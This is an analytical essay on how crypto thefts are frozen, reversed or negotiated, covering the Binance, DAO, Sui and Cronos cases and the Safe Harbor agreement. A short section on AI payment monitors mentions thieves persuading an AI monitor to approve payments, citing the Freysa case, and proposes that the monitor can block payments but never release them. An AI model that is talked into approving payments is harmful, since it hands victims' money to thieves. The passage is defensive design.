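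The Binance hack shows that how much can be frozen depends on which assets the thief takes. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that hackers emptied most of the exchange's online wallets in about 20 minutes. Tether froze $971 million of its dollar token 37 minutes after that, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the two companies had frozen more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. But the hackers also held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

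Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that the frozen total had risen to $2.85 billion by late November, although Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered. A thief who moves quickly can also swap assets that an issuer can freeze for ones, like bitcoin, that no issuer can. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) describes stolen assets that ended up as about 2,300 bitcoin.

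An issuer that can freeze stolen tokens may not do so. During the Drift theft in April, the attacker moved more than $230 million of Circle's token from Solana to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer service. The investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle had six hours to act, according to The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover*. Circle says it freezes tokens only when the law requires it, ThreatCluster reports. Circle's much faster response in October suggests that it can act within the hour, but the company with the payment agent should find out beforehand whom to call and what Circle would need.

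Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a Security Council for such emergencies. About 58 hours after the KelpDAO theft, the council froze 30,766 ether worth $71 million. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council changed the network's code so that it could send a transaction as if it were the thief, moved the ether to an address that only a later vote can unlock, and then changed the code back. The council took far longer to act than the 60 to 90 minutes in Elem and Talmon's data, and the freeze worked because the thieves had left the ether where it was. Less than five hours later, they began to scatter much of the ether they held on Ethereum. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the council used its powers again after the Binance theft to recover about $30 million.

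The best result came from quickly halting two networks. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on voting tokens and used them to take control of two applications holding $9.5 million. Neutron paused, and then validators paused Cosmos Hub, a neighbouring network the attacker was using to move the money out. The attacker escaped with $1.8 million. That makes r, the share of the funds kept from the attacker, 81%, which would pass the 75% mark for the $10 million fund. Yet the attacker still made almost 90 times the cost of the tokens. Whether others try the same attack depends less on r than on whether this attacker is caught.

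### What a freeze costs bystanders

Achieving that result left Cosmos Hub's users unable to make transactions for about 24 hours. In late November, its validators stopped the network again, this time to repair a flaw that nobody had exploited, and the exchange Gemini suspended transfers of the network's token, according to Basis Desk's *Cosmos Hub Halts to Patch Security Flaw* (2026).

Even a narrower freeze can affect people who had nothing to do with the theft. The KelpDAO thieves had borrowed their ether from Aave, a large lending platform, against unbacked tokens. Aave then froze its ether markets on five networks, although the thieves had used only two. The freeze affected 6,077 lenders with $4.87 billion in ether, according to *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit*. BlockSec defends the decision because anyone holding the same tokens could have drained the remaining markets in the same way.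 Issuers' freezes are more precise, but they can still affect the wrong people. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) points out that some of the wallets the two companies froze after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers.

Elem and Talmon's formula treats disruption as a single shock, on the grounds that a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That is plausible for hours but not for days. Four days after the KelpDAO theft, five of Aave's six affected ether markets were still frozen, and people who couldn't reach their money all that time were surely worse off than if they had been locked out for an afternoon. A supplier won't notice if the company's payments stop for an hour, but may stop delivering after two weeks. The company can limit this harm by making any freeze of the whole fund lapse after 24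 hours unless a wider group renews it, while keeping suspicious payments on hold.

### False alarms and AI monitors

Issuers sometimes freeze funds when there is no attack, which only does harm. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (2026) reports that Circle froze legitimate business accounts in connection with a sealed US court case a few days before the Drift theft. Critics could therefore accuse Circle of freezing too readily in the court case and too slowly after the theft, all within two weeks. An issuer that lowers its standard of evidence to catch more thieves will also freeze more innocent customers.

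AI monitors make this trade-off harder to manage because they can watch every payment and act within seconds. Suppose a monitor examines all 10,000 payments the company makes each month and wrongly flags one in 1,000. It would raise 120 false alarms a year. With a 20% yearly chance of attack, only about one alarm in 600 would be real, and staff who had dismissed hundreds of false ones might well dismiss the real one too.

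The cost of false alarms depends on what the monitor can stop. If each one holds a single payment until someone checks it, using $50 of staff time, 120 false alarms a year cost $6,000. If each one froze the whole fund and caused $0.3 million of disruption, they would cost $36 million. An AI monitor with ordinary accuracy can therefore be given the power to hold one payment, or all payments to one supplier, but not to freeze the whole fund.

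A fund-wide automatic pause would be worth having only if it very rarely triggered by mistake. With the $1 million hourly limit in place, a pause within one minute would save about $1.23 million per attack compared with waiting for the council. At a 20% annual chance of attack, that is worth about $0.25 million a year. One false alarm a year would cost more than that unless staff could lift the pause quickly. Without the limit, a fast thief could take the whole $10 million before the council met, so the same pause could be worth far more.

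The company could reserve the fund-wide pause for a fixed trigger that rarely occurs by accident, such as payments reaching the hourly limit at night. The AI monitor can look for subtler signs, such as a familiar supplier whose invoices suddenly have a new style and new bank details. A thief may try to persuade the monitor to approve a payment, as players did with Freysa, so the monitor should be able to stop payments but never to release them or override the fixed rules. If the thief fools the monitor, the hourly limit and the delay still apply.

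## Deciding whether to reverse a theft

A freeze keeps stolen money from the thief but doesn't return it to the victims. Returning it requires either changing the record of who owns it or making whoever holds it hand it over. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Method | Who must agree | How long it takes | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the record (a rollback) | Enough validators to restart the network from an earlier block | About 11 hours on Cronos | Everyone who used the network in the erased period |
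| Changing the rules to move particular balances | Most validators, and the users who run the new software | A week to approve on Sui, about 30 days on Gnosis Chain, 33 days on Ethereum | Anyone with a fair claim to those balances |
| Destroying stolen tokens and issuing new ones | Whoever controls the token | Potentially hours, since it needs no public vote | Anyone who bought the stolen tokens |
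| A court order to an exchange, issuer or other intermediary | A judge, and an intermediary within the court's reach | Often months or years | Usually few people outside the case |

A court order is the only one of these that also works on money in a bank. The law firm Davis Polk describes a case in which a court held that it could order a crypto service's operators to do their best to supply details of the Binance accounts that had received allegedly stolen funds, and where the money went next. An order like this only locates the money, so the victims may need another one to get it back. It is also hard to enforce if nobody knows who runs the service.

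### Ethereum's fork after The DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract and drained more than $50 million in ether. The fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the ether until 27 July, according to the news site cryptonewz (2016), so the Ethereum community had almost six weeks to decide what to do.

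Ethereum's community chose a hard fork, which is a change to a blockchain's rules that older software can't follow. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, set out the plan five days before it took effect and wrote that "no decision is the right one". At an agreed block, the fork would move all the ether in a list of accounts to a recovery contract, from which investors could withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. A vote among ether holders would settle whether Ethereum's main software adopted the fork by default. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that about 87% of the votes were in favour. The fork went ahead on 20 July and moved about 12 million ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners, who did the work that validators do now, had followed it.

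The Ethereum fork changed only the listed accounts and left everybody else's transactions in place. Fortune (2016) nonetheless called it a "full rollback" of the malicious transactions, and others have written, incorrectly, that Ethereum went back to the time before the theft.

The large majorities may overstate how many people wanted the fork. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes it as an emergency action by a fairly small group of influential people, which everyone else ratified by adopting the new software. Miners also had reason to follow the side they expected to win, because coins mined on an abandoned chain would be worth little. In one mining pool, 65% of the votes opposed the fork, but the pool joined it anyway because the other large pools had.

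The minority kept the original chain running under the name Ethereum Classic. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explained that anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains. Nobody had moved the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic, so the thief still had them. A reversal that splits a network therefore leaves the thief with whatever the stolen coins are worth on the original chain.

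### The vote on Sui

Sui's validators had already frozen $162 million when they voted on recovering funds from the Cetus theft of 22 May 2025. About $60 million more had reached Ethereum, according to Analytics Insight's *Sui Validators Approve Cetus Recovery Plan to Unlock $162M in Frozen Funds*, and a vote on Sui could not recover it.

Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes the voting rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the currency that it and its backers had pledged as security. To pass, the proposal needed more "yes" than "no" votes, and more than half of the stake had to vote "yes" or "no". The foundation excluded its own stake to stay neutral, and holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another. Voting could have lasted seven days but ended after two, with 90.9% of the stake in favour.

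The resulting rule change let a chosen address act as the thief for only two transactions, both specified beforehand. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six keys to approve a payment. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each, so no single organisation could spend the money.

### Three repairs after thefts in late 2025

After the theft from Balancer in November 2025, StakeWise, whose tokens represent currency pledged to secure a network, recovered $20.7 million. It had given emergency powers to a group of seven signers, only one of which was its own core team. Elem and Talmon report that the group destroyed stolen StakeWise tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones to an address under community control, without disturbing other users. At the end of the month, the exchange-and-lending project Yearn recovered about $2.4 million from a separate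 theft in the same way, with help from the company that had issued the tokens.

Gnosis Chain took longer to recover $9.4 million from the Balancer theft. The board that runs its bridge stopped several major tokens from leaving the chain, and a temporary rule change froze the stolen funds. The community then approved a hard fork, which recovered the funds in December.

Flow first planned to deal with that month's counterfeit tokens through a rollback. cryptonewz (2025) reports that one critic warned of unresolved debts to people who had moved assets on or off the network in the period to be erased. Suppose a user had moved $10,000 from Flow to Ethereum during that time. After a rollback, the user would have $10,000 on each network, and the bridge would be $10,000 short. Someone who had moved money the other way could lose all of it.

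Flow dropped the rollback after a backlash. Its validators instead approved temporary powers for an official account, and a council destroyed the counterfeit tokens. This plan spared nearly all of Flow's users, but it relied on powers that don't exist in normal operation. One analyst praised it as having no implications for decentralisation, which seems too generous.

### The Cronos rollback

Cronos rolled back its blockchain after the theft from the lending platform Tectonic on 30 August 2026. Early reports put the theft at about $75 million, but Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) found that they had counted only the money sent to one wallet. The total was $120.4 million. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the rollback reversed $111.2 million of this and that $9.19 million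 had already left the network. The recovery share, r, is about 92%, the same as on the earlier figures.

To reverse the theft, the validators erased almost two hours of everyone's transactions on Cronos. In one pool, Bitquery counted 638 trades from 236 addresses in the 17 minutes around the attacker's price manipulation, and the attacker made only three of them. A rollback takes the gain from anyone who sold at the inflated price and refunds anyone who bought at it.

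The rollback also returned the thief's $5 million in collateral, which a rule change aimed at the thief's accounts could have seized. Tectonic's lenders got everything back even though $9.19 million had gone, so the loss probably passed to the bridges and exchanges that had paid out on other networks. Cronos was still settling accounts with them a week later.

Other networks have planned reversals of both kinds this year. After somebody created trillions of forged Harmony tokens, the network planned to discard blocks, Faridi reported in August in *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit* (2026). Polygon is preparing a narrower change for 10 December, according to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026). The change covers five blocked addresses, one linked to the Binance theft. Anyone will be able to start the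 transfer, but the new rules fix where the money goes.

Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum could hardly roll back their chains as Cronos did, because thousands of independent operators would have to coordinate. A narrow rule change is easier to agree on than a rollback, as Ethereum found in 2016, but Ethereum had time to agree because The DAO's thief could not use the money for 40 days. If the company with the payment agent keeps its fund in ether, it should assume that nobody will reverse a theft.

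### How thieves respond to an expected reversal

A reversal reaches only the money still on the network. If s is the chance that the community reverses a theft, and e is the share that escapes first, then

r = s × (1 − e)

The table applies this to the $10 million fund, using the same invented figures as before. The first two rows use the shares of stolen money that left Cronos and Sui.

| Share that escapes (e) | r if reversal is certain | Value of an attack | r if reversal has a 50% chance | Value of an attack |
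|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as on Cronos | 92% | −$0.05 million | 46% | $2.5 million |
| 27%, as on Sui | 73% | $1.0 million | 37% | $3.1 million |
| 60% | 40% | $2.9 million | 20% | $4.0 million |

The attack is unprofitable only if reversal is guaranteed and very little of the stolen money escapes. If as much escapes as did from Sui, an attack is worth slightly more than the $0.9 million that a finder can expect from a $1 million bounty, even when reversal is guaranteed.

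Thieves can also make e larger by hurrying. The Cronos thief tested a bridge ten days before the attack and began using it about three minutes after the theft. The last batch of stolen funds left 83 seconds before the network halted. After Arbitrum's council moved the KelpDAO thieves' ether out of their reach, the thieves began converting funds on Ethereum to bitcoin, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

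A thief who hurries to move the funds out before a reversal pays more in fees and sells at worse prices. If hurrying costs 20% of the haul, a thief will hurry whenever waiting would lose more than that on average. The thief then loses 20% because of the threat of a reversal, but the victims get nothing back. To recover the money as well, a network must limit how fast funds can leave through its bridges.

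### Innocent buyers

Suppose a thief sells $1 million of stolen tokens for $900,000 to a trader who doesn't know they were stolen, then moves the payment to another network. If the community takes the tokens back, the victim recovers everything and the trader loses $900,000. If it doesn't, the victim loses $1 million. The thief keeps the payment either way, so in this case a reversal only determines which innocent person loses money.

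Reversing a theft could still deter later thieves. A buyer who sees a 50% chance of losing the tokens will pay at most half price for them, which reduces k, the share of the haul that a thief keeps after laundering. But buyers would be just as wary of honest sellers whose tokens they couldn't trace, which would hurt everyone who uses the token.

A reasonable compromise is to take back only what remains in the thief's accounts or has passed to people who gave nothing for it. The changes on Sui and Polygon both list particular addresses. Targeting is harder once the thief has mixed the money with other people's. When Cronos halted, about $60 million of the stolen money was in a trading pool, and the thief owned 75% of that pool. Anyone designing a targeted change would have had to work out what belonged to the other owners. The rollback avoided this problem by undoing everyone's trades, and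 that is the best argument for using a rollback despite the harm to bystanders.

### Careless owners

An owner who expects a theft to be reversed has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a yearly security review costs the company $200,000 and lowers the chance of losing the whole $10 million fund from 10% to 5%. If stolen money can't be recovered, the review saves an expected $500,000. If a reversal would return 75% of the money, the review saves an expected $125,000, which is less than it costs, so the company does better by skipping it. Skipping reviews leads to more thefts, and everyone else on the network then faces more halts and reversals.

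The network can correct this by charging owners when it recovers their funds. If the company had to give up 20% of the recovered $7.5 million, a theft would cost it $4 million in total, and the review would only just pay for itself. The network could use the charge to compensate people whose transactions the reversal disrupted.

Many of the victims in the real cases were customers who had deposited money with a platform. Charging them would do little to make the platform more careful, so the charge should fall on the platform. Cetus's recovery plan partly did this by using Cetus's own treasury and a loan from the Sui Foundation to cover what the frozen funds didn't. None of these cases shows whether owners became more careless after a rescue, and the risk that a reversal will fail presumably keeps some of them careful.

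### Promises that are hard to keep

A community might promise never to reverse a theft, so that users can trust its records, or always to reverse one, so that thieves stay away. Both promises are hard to believe. Suppose a reversal costs the network $50 million in disruption and lost trust, and recovers 90% of the stolen money. Once a theft has happened, reversing it is worthwhile if the theft exceeds about $56 million. A community that promised never to reverse thefts will therefore want to break its promise after a $120 million theft, and one that promised always to reverse them will want to let a $10 million theft stand.

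Thieves can make the same calculation, so they will expect a reversal only for thefts above $56 million, whatever the community has promised. A thief who could take $60 million would do better to stop at $50 million and keep it.

The real cases fit this pattern fairly well. Tectonic held almost half of all the money deposited on Cronos, so leaving the theft in place could have ruined the network. Only about $3.9 million was stolen on Flow, which gave up its rollback once the harm to others became clear. Balancer had let its pause switch expire on some pools as a guarantee against interference, but Gnosis Chain still changed its rules to recover money stolen from Balancer. Elem and Talmon describe a paradox in which communities demand intervention during a crisis but distrust the power to intervene at other times.

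A project's promise not to intervene is more believable if it destroys its power to intervene. After recovering stolen funds, StakeWise's team called a vote on giving up the power it had just used. Giving up that power would bind only StakeWise, though, since the validators of the underlying network can still change the rules.

A promise to intervene is easier to make believable, because the community can reduce the cost of keeping it. If a prepared, narrow procedure cuts the cost of a reversal from $50 million to $1 million, reversing a theft is worthwhile above about $1.1 million. Thieves then have reason to expect the community to reverse almost any theft worth attempting, provided the money is still there.

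### The dispute over final records

The best argument for making transactions final is that it protects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who sells a car for tokens needs to know that nobody will take the payment back next week. The Sui upgrade moved stolen money without the thief's signature, and validators can do the same to anyone. Governments and powerful insiders will also want to use this power. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, for reasons unrelated to recovering money for hack victims.

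A vote doesn't necessarily prevent abuse. When Cronos voted earlier on whether to reverse the destruction of a large number of tokens, early votes were strongly against the proposal. CryptoSlate's *Crypto.com influence stirs controversy in Cronos token burn reversal* reports that in the final hours, large validators cast 3.35 billion tokens' worth of votes and swung the result in favour of Crypto.com, the company behind the network. Deciding what counts as theft also leaves room for bias. Without forging any signature, Tectonic's attacker pushed up a token's price and borrowed against it, as the platform's program allowed. A community that calls this theft could use the same reasoning to cancel a clever trade that embarrassed a powerful member.

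The case for reversal is that a final record protects whoever holds the money, including a thief. Stolen money pays for the search for the next flaw, so a network that leaves it with the thief helps finance later attacks on its own users. Cronos's team argued that restarting without a rollback "would have left the borrowed assets in the attacker's control". Supporters can also cite Ethereum's 2016 fork, which critics warned would have devastating consequences. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) found Ethereum in good health five years later, with only Bitcoin worth more.

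Ethereum's survival is limited evidence for reversal, because it is a single case and the network had many other attractions. A stronger argument is that the power to reverse a theft already exists, with or without written rules, on any network whose operators can agree to change its software. Without rules, a small group has to improvise when the next large theft occurs. The argument for final records is most persuasive against rollbacks and standing powers to move anyone's money, and much less persuasive against a change like Sui's, which named two transactions and then expired.

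Even a narrow change can set a precedent. *Allow recovery of MtGox stolen funds (79,956 BTC)* proposes a new Bitcoin rule to recover coins stolen from the exchange Mt. Gox. It points out that the rule would cover a single address, that a Japanese court process already exists to distribute the money, and that any further case would need a separate change. The next group of victims would still cite Mt. Gox, just as supporters of other reversals cite The DAO.

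### Rules to publish before a theft

A community can limit arbitrary decisions by publishing its criteria in advance. In January 2026, Gnosis co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors that the Gnosis core team might consider, including the type and novelty of the exploit, whether anyone had audited the program, and the share of the network's funds affected. Elem and Talmon then recommended that Gnosis set a threshold for each factor, combine the factors into a weighted score, and publish the method before another theft. The thresholds below are invented examples.

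| Criterion | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Size | At least $1 million, counting linked thefts together |
| Certainty | Two independent investigators agree that it was a theft and on which accounts hold the money |
| Time elapsed | A freeze within 24 hours and a vote within 14 days |
| Third parties | No erasing of unrelated transactions, and no taking from people who paid a fair price |
| Who decides | A council may freeze, but only a wider vote may reverse |

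Under a weighted score, a very large theft could earn enough points to outweigh serious doubt about who owns the money. Every reversal should therefore require certainty and the protection of third parties. The size requirement can be more flexible, since size mainly determines whether a reversal is worth the effort. Counting linked thefts together stops a thief from avoiding reversal by taking $900,000 at a time.

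The time limit protects people who later receive stolen tokens, which reach more people each day. It would rule out the Mt. Gox proposal, even though those coins sit at a single known address. A community could allow late claims on money that has not moved since the theft, because nobody else relies on it.

If freezing stolen funds and reversing the theft are separate decisions, the first can be made quickly and the second can win wide acceptance. On Arbitrum, nine of the 12 council members approved the emergency action against the KelpDAO thieves, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*, but only a wider vote can release the money. The rules for that vote should exclude anyone who stands to receive the funds. They should also extend the deadline whenever late votes change the result, so that a few large holders can't decide it in the final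 hours.

The company with the payment agent can't write these rules for a public network, but it can read them before deciding where to keep its fund. It can also put its own version into its contracts with suppliers. A supplier might agree to return any payment that the company proves fraudulent within 30 days, unless the supplier has already delivered goods for it in good faith.

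## Bargaining with attackers and protecting rescuers

A reversal takes back stolen money without the thief's consent. Many victims first try bargaining, offering the thief a share of the money for returning the rest. A thief who accepts can look much like a white hat who took the money to stop someone else from stealing it, since both move funds without permission and then return most of them.

*'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that self-described white hats took $320 million from the Liquid Network, then bargained in public for about 12 hours with Blockstream, which runs the network. They told Blockstream to fix the flaw first, then returned $266.5 million and kept about $47 million, or 15% of the bitcoin they had taken, as a "reward". An owner needs rules that pay a real rescuer promptly without rewarding people who take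 the money first and set their own price.

### What each side would accept

Suppose a thief has emptied the company's $10 million fund. The exploit has already worked, so q no longer matters. If the thief keeps the money, freezes and laundering will leave k × (1 − r) × V, and the thief still faces the expected penalty, L. Assume for now that returning the money removes the penalty. Without a deal, the company loses (1 − r) × V. Both sides therefore gain from any fee within this range:

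k × (1 − r) × V − L < fee < (1 − r) × V

| Share the company would recover without a deal (r) | Least the thief would accept | Most the company would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.5 million | $10 million |
| 50% | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 75% | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |
| 90% | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |

If the two sides agree about r, there is always room for a deal here, because laundering wastes part of the money and returning it avoids the penalty. If they disagree, the talks can fail. A thief who thinks the company will recover only 25% wants at least $4.75 million, while a company that expects to recover 75% will pay at most $2.5 million.

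Victims often offer about 10%, which is $1 million for this fund. A thief would accept that only if they expected the company to recover at least 79% without a deal. If identifying the thief raises the chance of punishment from 5% to 60%, L rises from $0.5 million to $6 million, and $1 million is just enough even when the company can recover nothing.

The final fee depends largely on who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) analyses an attacker who has gained control of a validator and threatens to trigger a penalty on its deposit. The attacker names the ransom, so he asks for the most the victim would pay, and the victim pays it. If the company lets the thief name the fee when r is 75%, it could pay $2.5 million for a deal the thief would have accepted at $1.25 million.

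### Poly Network and Euler

In August 2021, a hacker took about $610 million from the bridge Poly Network. Tether froze $33 million of it, and Poly Network asked exchanges and miners to block the rest. A day later the hacker announced a plan to return everything, claiming to have taken it only to expose the flaw. Neither side had much reason to trust the other, so the hacker put much of the money in a wallet that needed signatures from both. Poly Network had all the money back after 15 days. The hacker may have returned it partly because it was so hard to spend, since Elem and Talmon list the case as one in which validators coordinated a response.

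Poly Network called the hacker "Mr. White Hat" and offered a $500,000 reward and the title of chief security adviser. The bounty programme it opened later had a top reward of $100,000. Anyone comparing the two figures could conclude that Poly Network valued stealing and returning funds five times as highly as reporting a vulnerability.

The lending platform Euler lost $197 million in March 2023 and recovered its money about three weeks later after negotiating with the thief. Euler first offered to let the thief keep 10%. When this didn't lead to a quick agreement, it offered $1 million for information leading to an arrest. In the model, this reward raises L and so lowers the fee a thief will accept, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much it contributed to the recovery.

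### Offers in 2025 and 2026

The exchange GMX lost about $42 million in July 2025 and got most of it back after letting the thief keep about $5 million. The thieves who robbed Cetus and Balancer that year ignored similar offers. Cetus offered about $6 million, but its thief had already moved some $60 million out of the Sui validators' reach. If laundering leaves 70% of that, the thief could expect about $42 million, so the model predicts the refusal. Balancer offered up to 20%, which is more generous than usual but far below 70%.

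Offers to attackers now follow a common pattern. In October 2026, someone created 10 million tokens of the project Cysic without permission and exchanged some of them for ether. According to EconoTimes' *Cysic Offers 30.652 Ether (ETH) Bounty for Return of Exploit Proceeds*, the project then offered to let the attacker keep 10% of about 306 ether if the rest was returned within 72 hours of the notice appearing on the blockchain.

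Victims usually make these offers in messages attached to transactions, because they have no other way to reach an anonymous thief. *Talking Transactions* (2025) examined more than 400,000 transactions with messages on Ethereum. The most valuable one in English was a thief's return of 3,997.9 ether to the exchange Huobi. Only 4.5% of the addresses took part in a two-way conversation, but those addresses include advertisers and people sending birthday wishes, so the figure isn't a response rate for thieves. Successful returns attract more attention than ignored messages, so the famous cases probably make bargaining look more effective than it is.

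### How a generous fee teaches people to steal

A victim who pays for a return is also telling the next finder what a theft is worth. When r is 75%, an attack on the fund and a report under the $1 million bounty are both worth $0.9 million. If thieves expect the company to pay the least they would accept, $1.25 million, the attack is still worth $0.9 million. Any higher fee makes the attack more attractive. Suppose the two sides split the difference and settle on $1.875 million. The thief has an 80% chance of earning that fee and a 20% chance of failing and facing the penalty, so the attack is worth

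0.8 × $1.875 million − 0.2 × $0.5 million = $1.4 million

The company has partly undone the effect of its freeze, and would now need a bounty of about $1.6 million to make reporting pay as well as attacking.

The effect may be larger on people who would never have become ordinary thieves. Without a deal, a researcher who doesn't know how to launder money and strongly fears prison gains nothing from a theft. A fee with a promise of forgiveness removes both obstacles. It also removes the risk of non-payment, because someone holding the money can keep the fee, while someone who reports a flaw has to trust the owner to pay.

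Despite this, each victim has a reason to pay. At the $1.875 million fee, the company loses $0.625 million less than it would by refusing. A policy of paying leaves it better off unless the policy increases the number of successful thefts by more than a third. The company also bears only part of that increase, because thieves encouraged by its payments may rob somebody else.

### Rules for an offer

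The most useful rule is never to pay an attacker more for returning stolen funds than a researcher would get for reporting the flaw. The return fee should be lower than the posted bounty, because researchers can't be sure a bounty will be paid. Someone who is certain that an exploit will work and has no fear of arrest would prefer a $1 million fee to a $1 million bounty with a 90% chance of payment. To make reporting the better choice, the fee has to be below $0.9 million, or below $0.5 million if researchers think the owner pays only half the time. Half of the posted bounty is a reasonable ceiling for an owner with a good payment record.

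A ceiling like this will prevent some recoveries. When r is 75%, no thief who reasons as in the model will accept $0.5 million, and the company misses a deal that could have saved it up to $1.25 million. The company will be tempted to make an exception, and thieves will expect it to. It can make the ceiling more credible by publishing it and by requiring an outsider, such as its insurer, to approve any higher payment.

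A short deadline gives a thief less time to stall while moving money, but it works only if missing it leaves the thief worse off. After 72 hours, the company could withdraw the fee and offer the same amount to anyone who helps identify the thief, including people who helped launder the money.

The company also shouldn't promise immunity. A victim can give up its own right to sue, but only the authorities can decide not to prosecute. In 2022, voters at the exchange Mango Markets let an attacker keep about $47 million and agreed not to seek a criminal investigation. US authorities arrested him two months later. A judge overturned his convictions in 2025, but for reasons unrelated to the agreement. If a thief still faces half of the penalty after returning the money, the least that the thief will accept rises by $0.25 million. An honest offer therefore costs more than one that falsely promises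 immunity, at least until thieves stop believing such promises.

### Demands over an unreported flaw

In a scheme that IBM called bug poaching, hackers broke into a company's network, showed that they had been inside and demanded up to $30,000 to explain how they got in. IBM found about 30 targets in 2015, none of which had a bounty programme.

The company has less to gain from paying for a description of a flaw than from paying a thief to return money. A thief who returns $9 million no longer has it, but someone who sells a description of a flaw can still use the flaw, or sell the description again, until the company has fixed it. The company can also stop the agent and look for the flaw itself, an option that a robbed owner lacks. If doing so would cost $0.3 million in disruption and testers' fees, the company should never pay more than that for the description, even though an attack would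 take far more.

The threat also isn't credible if the hacker would gain nothing by carrying it out. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, the threat is credible only because the attacker does better by triggering the penalty than by walking away. A freeze that makes an attack unprofitable therefore weakens extortion too. The company's best reply to a demand is usually a link to its bounty programme, which offers everyone the same price.

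It should also keep a record of the exchange. Uber disguised its $100,000 payment to an extortionist as a bounty, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing justice and concealing a felony.

### The Safe Harbor Agreement

Rescuers may be committing a crime when they help an owner under attack. In August 2022, attackers took more than $190 million from the Nomad bridge over several hours. White hats were willing to step in but had no legal protection, according to *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* by Security Alliance, a non-profit group. The group responded with a standard agreement that owners can adopt before an attack. The agreement has 33 adopters with more than $60 billion in assets, according to the group's *Safe Harbor*.

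The table gives the main terms in *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials* (2023).

| Question | Term |
|---|---|
| When may someone step in? | During an attack, or when one is about to start and an ordinary report would come too late |
| Who may do it? | A competent person who did not start the attack, is not under sanctions and accepts the terms |
| Where must the money go? | To a recovery address that the owner has published |
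| By when? | As soon as is practicable, with an explanation to the owner if it takes more than six hours |
| What is the reward? | By default, 10% of the rescued money after fees, subject to any cap the owner sets |
| What if the owner objects? | The owner has 15 days to dispute the reward, and an arbitrator in Singapore settles serious disputes |
| What protection does the rescuer get? | The owner and its users give up their legal claims over the rescue |

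Suppose a white hat moves $6 million of the $10 million fund to safety during an attack and spends $100,000 on fees. The reward is 10% of the remaining $5.9 million, or $590,000. Owners can change these terms. ENS's *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement* caps all rewards for an incident at $250,000, requires rescuers to give their names, and pays them only after they return everything. Inverse Finance's *Safe Harbor Agreement* allows up to $1 million and lets rescuers stay anonymous. Anonymity saves time in an emergency but makes it harder to tell whether the rescuer is also the attacker.

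The agreement excludes anyone who stages an attack from one account and "rescues" the money with another. Such staging can be hard to prove, so Security Alliance advises owners to cap the rescue reward at or below their bug bounty. The ceiling on negotiated fees follows the same principle.

The condition that an attack must be under way or imminent does most to separate rescuers from people like the Liquid hackers, who apparently took the money before anyone else tried to. As a practical test, Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* says that someone with time to study the attack is probably not looking at an active one, and that anyone with time to build an exploit has time to call for help. Euler's *SEAL Safe Harbor* likewise treats its bug bounty as the preferred route and a rescue as an emergency measure.

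The promise doesn't bind governments, and it may not bind every user of a project that has no clear legal form. It doesn't protect rescuers who act negligently or whose statements about themselves are false. A legal defence fund can pay eligible researchers' fees but can't prevent a prosecution.

A botched rescue could leave owners worse off than the theft itself, though Security Alliance tells them that the worst outcome is the one they already face, in which the thief takes everything. A clumsy rescuer could lock tokens in a contract forever, or reveal an exploit that others then copy. Under the agreement, a rescuer who breaks the terms owes the owner no more than the amount of the reward, so the owner would bear most of the loss from a botched rescue.

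### Bots that copy an attack

Many attacks take only seconds, and few people can react that fast, so bots do much of the rescue work. When a bot spots an attack among the transactions waiting to enter a block, it copies the transaction, replaces the thief's address with its own and pays a higher fee to go first. The bot's owner can then return the money or keep it.

*BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) examined 158 attack transactions from January 2023 to May 2024. Only 17 were publicly visible before they took effect, because most attackers sent theirs privately to the companies that assemble blocks. Bots that tried to go first saved less than 9% of the total loss.

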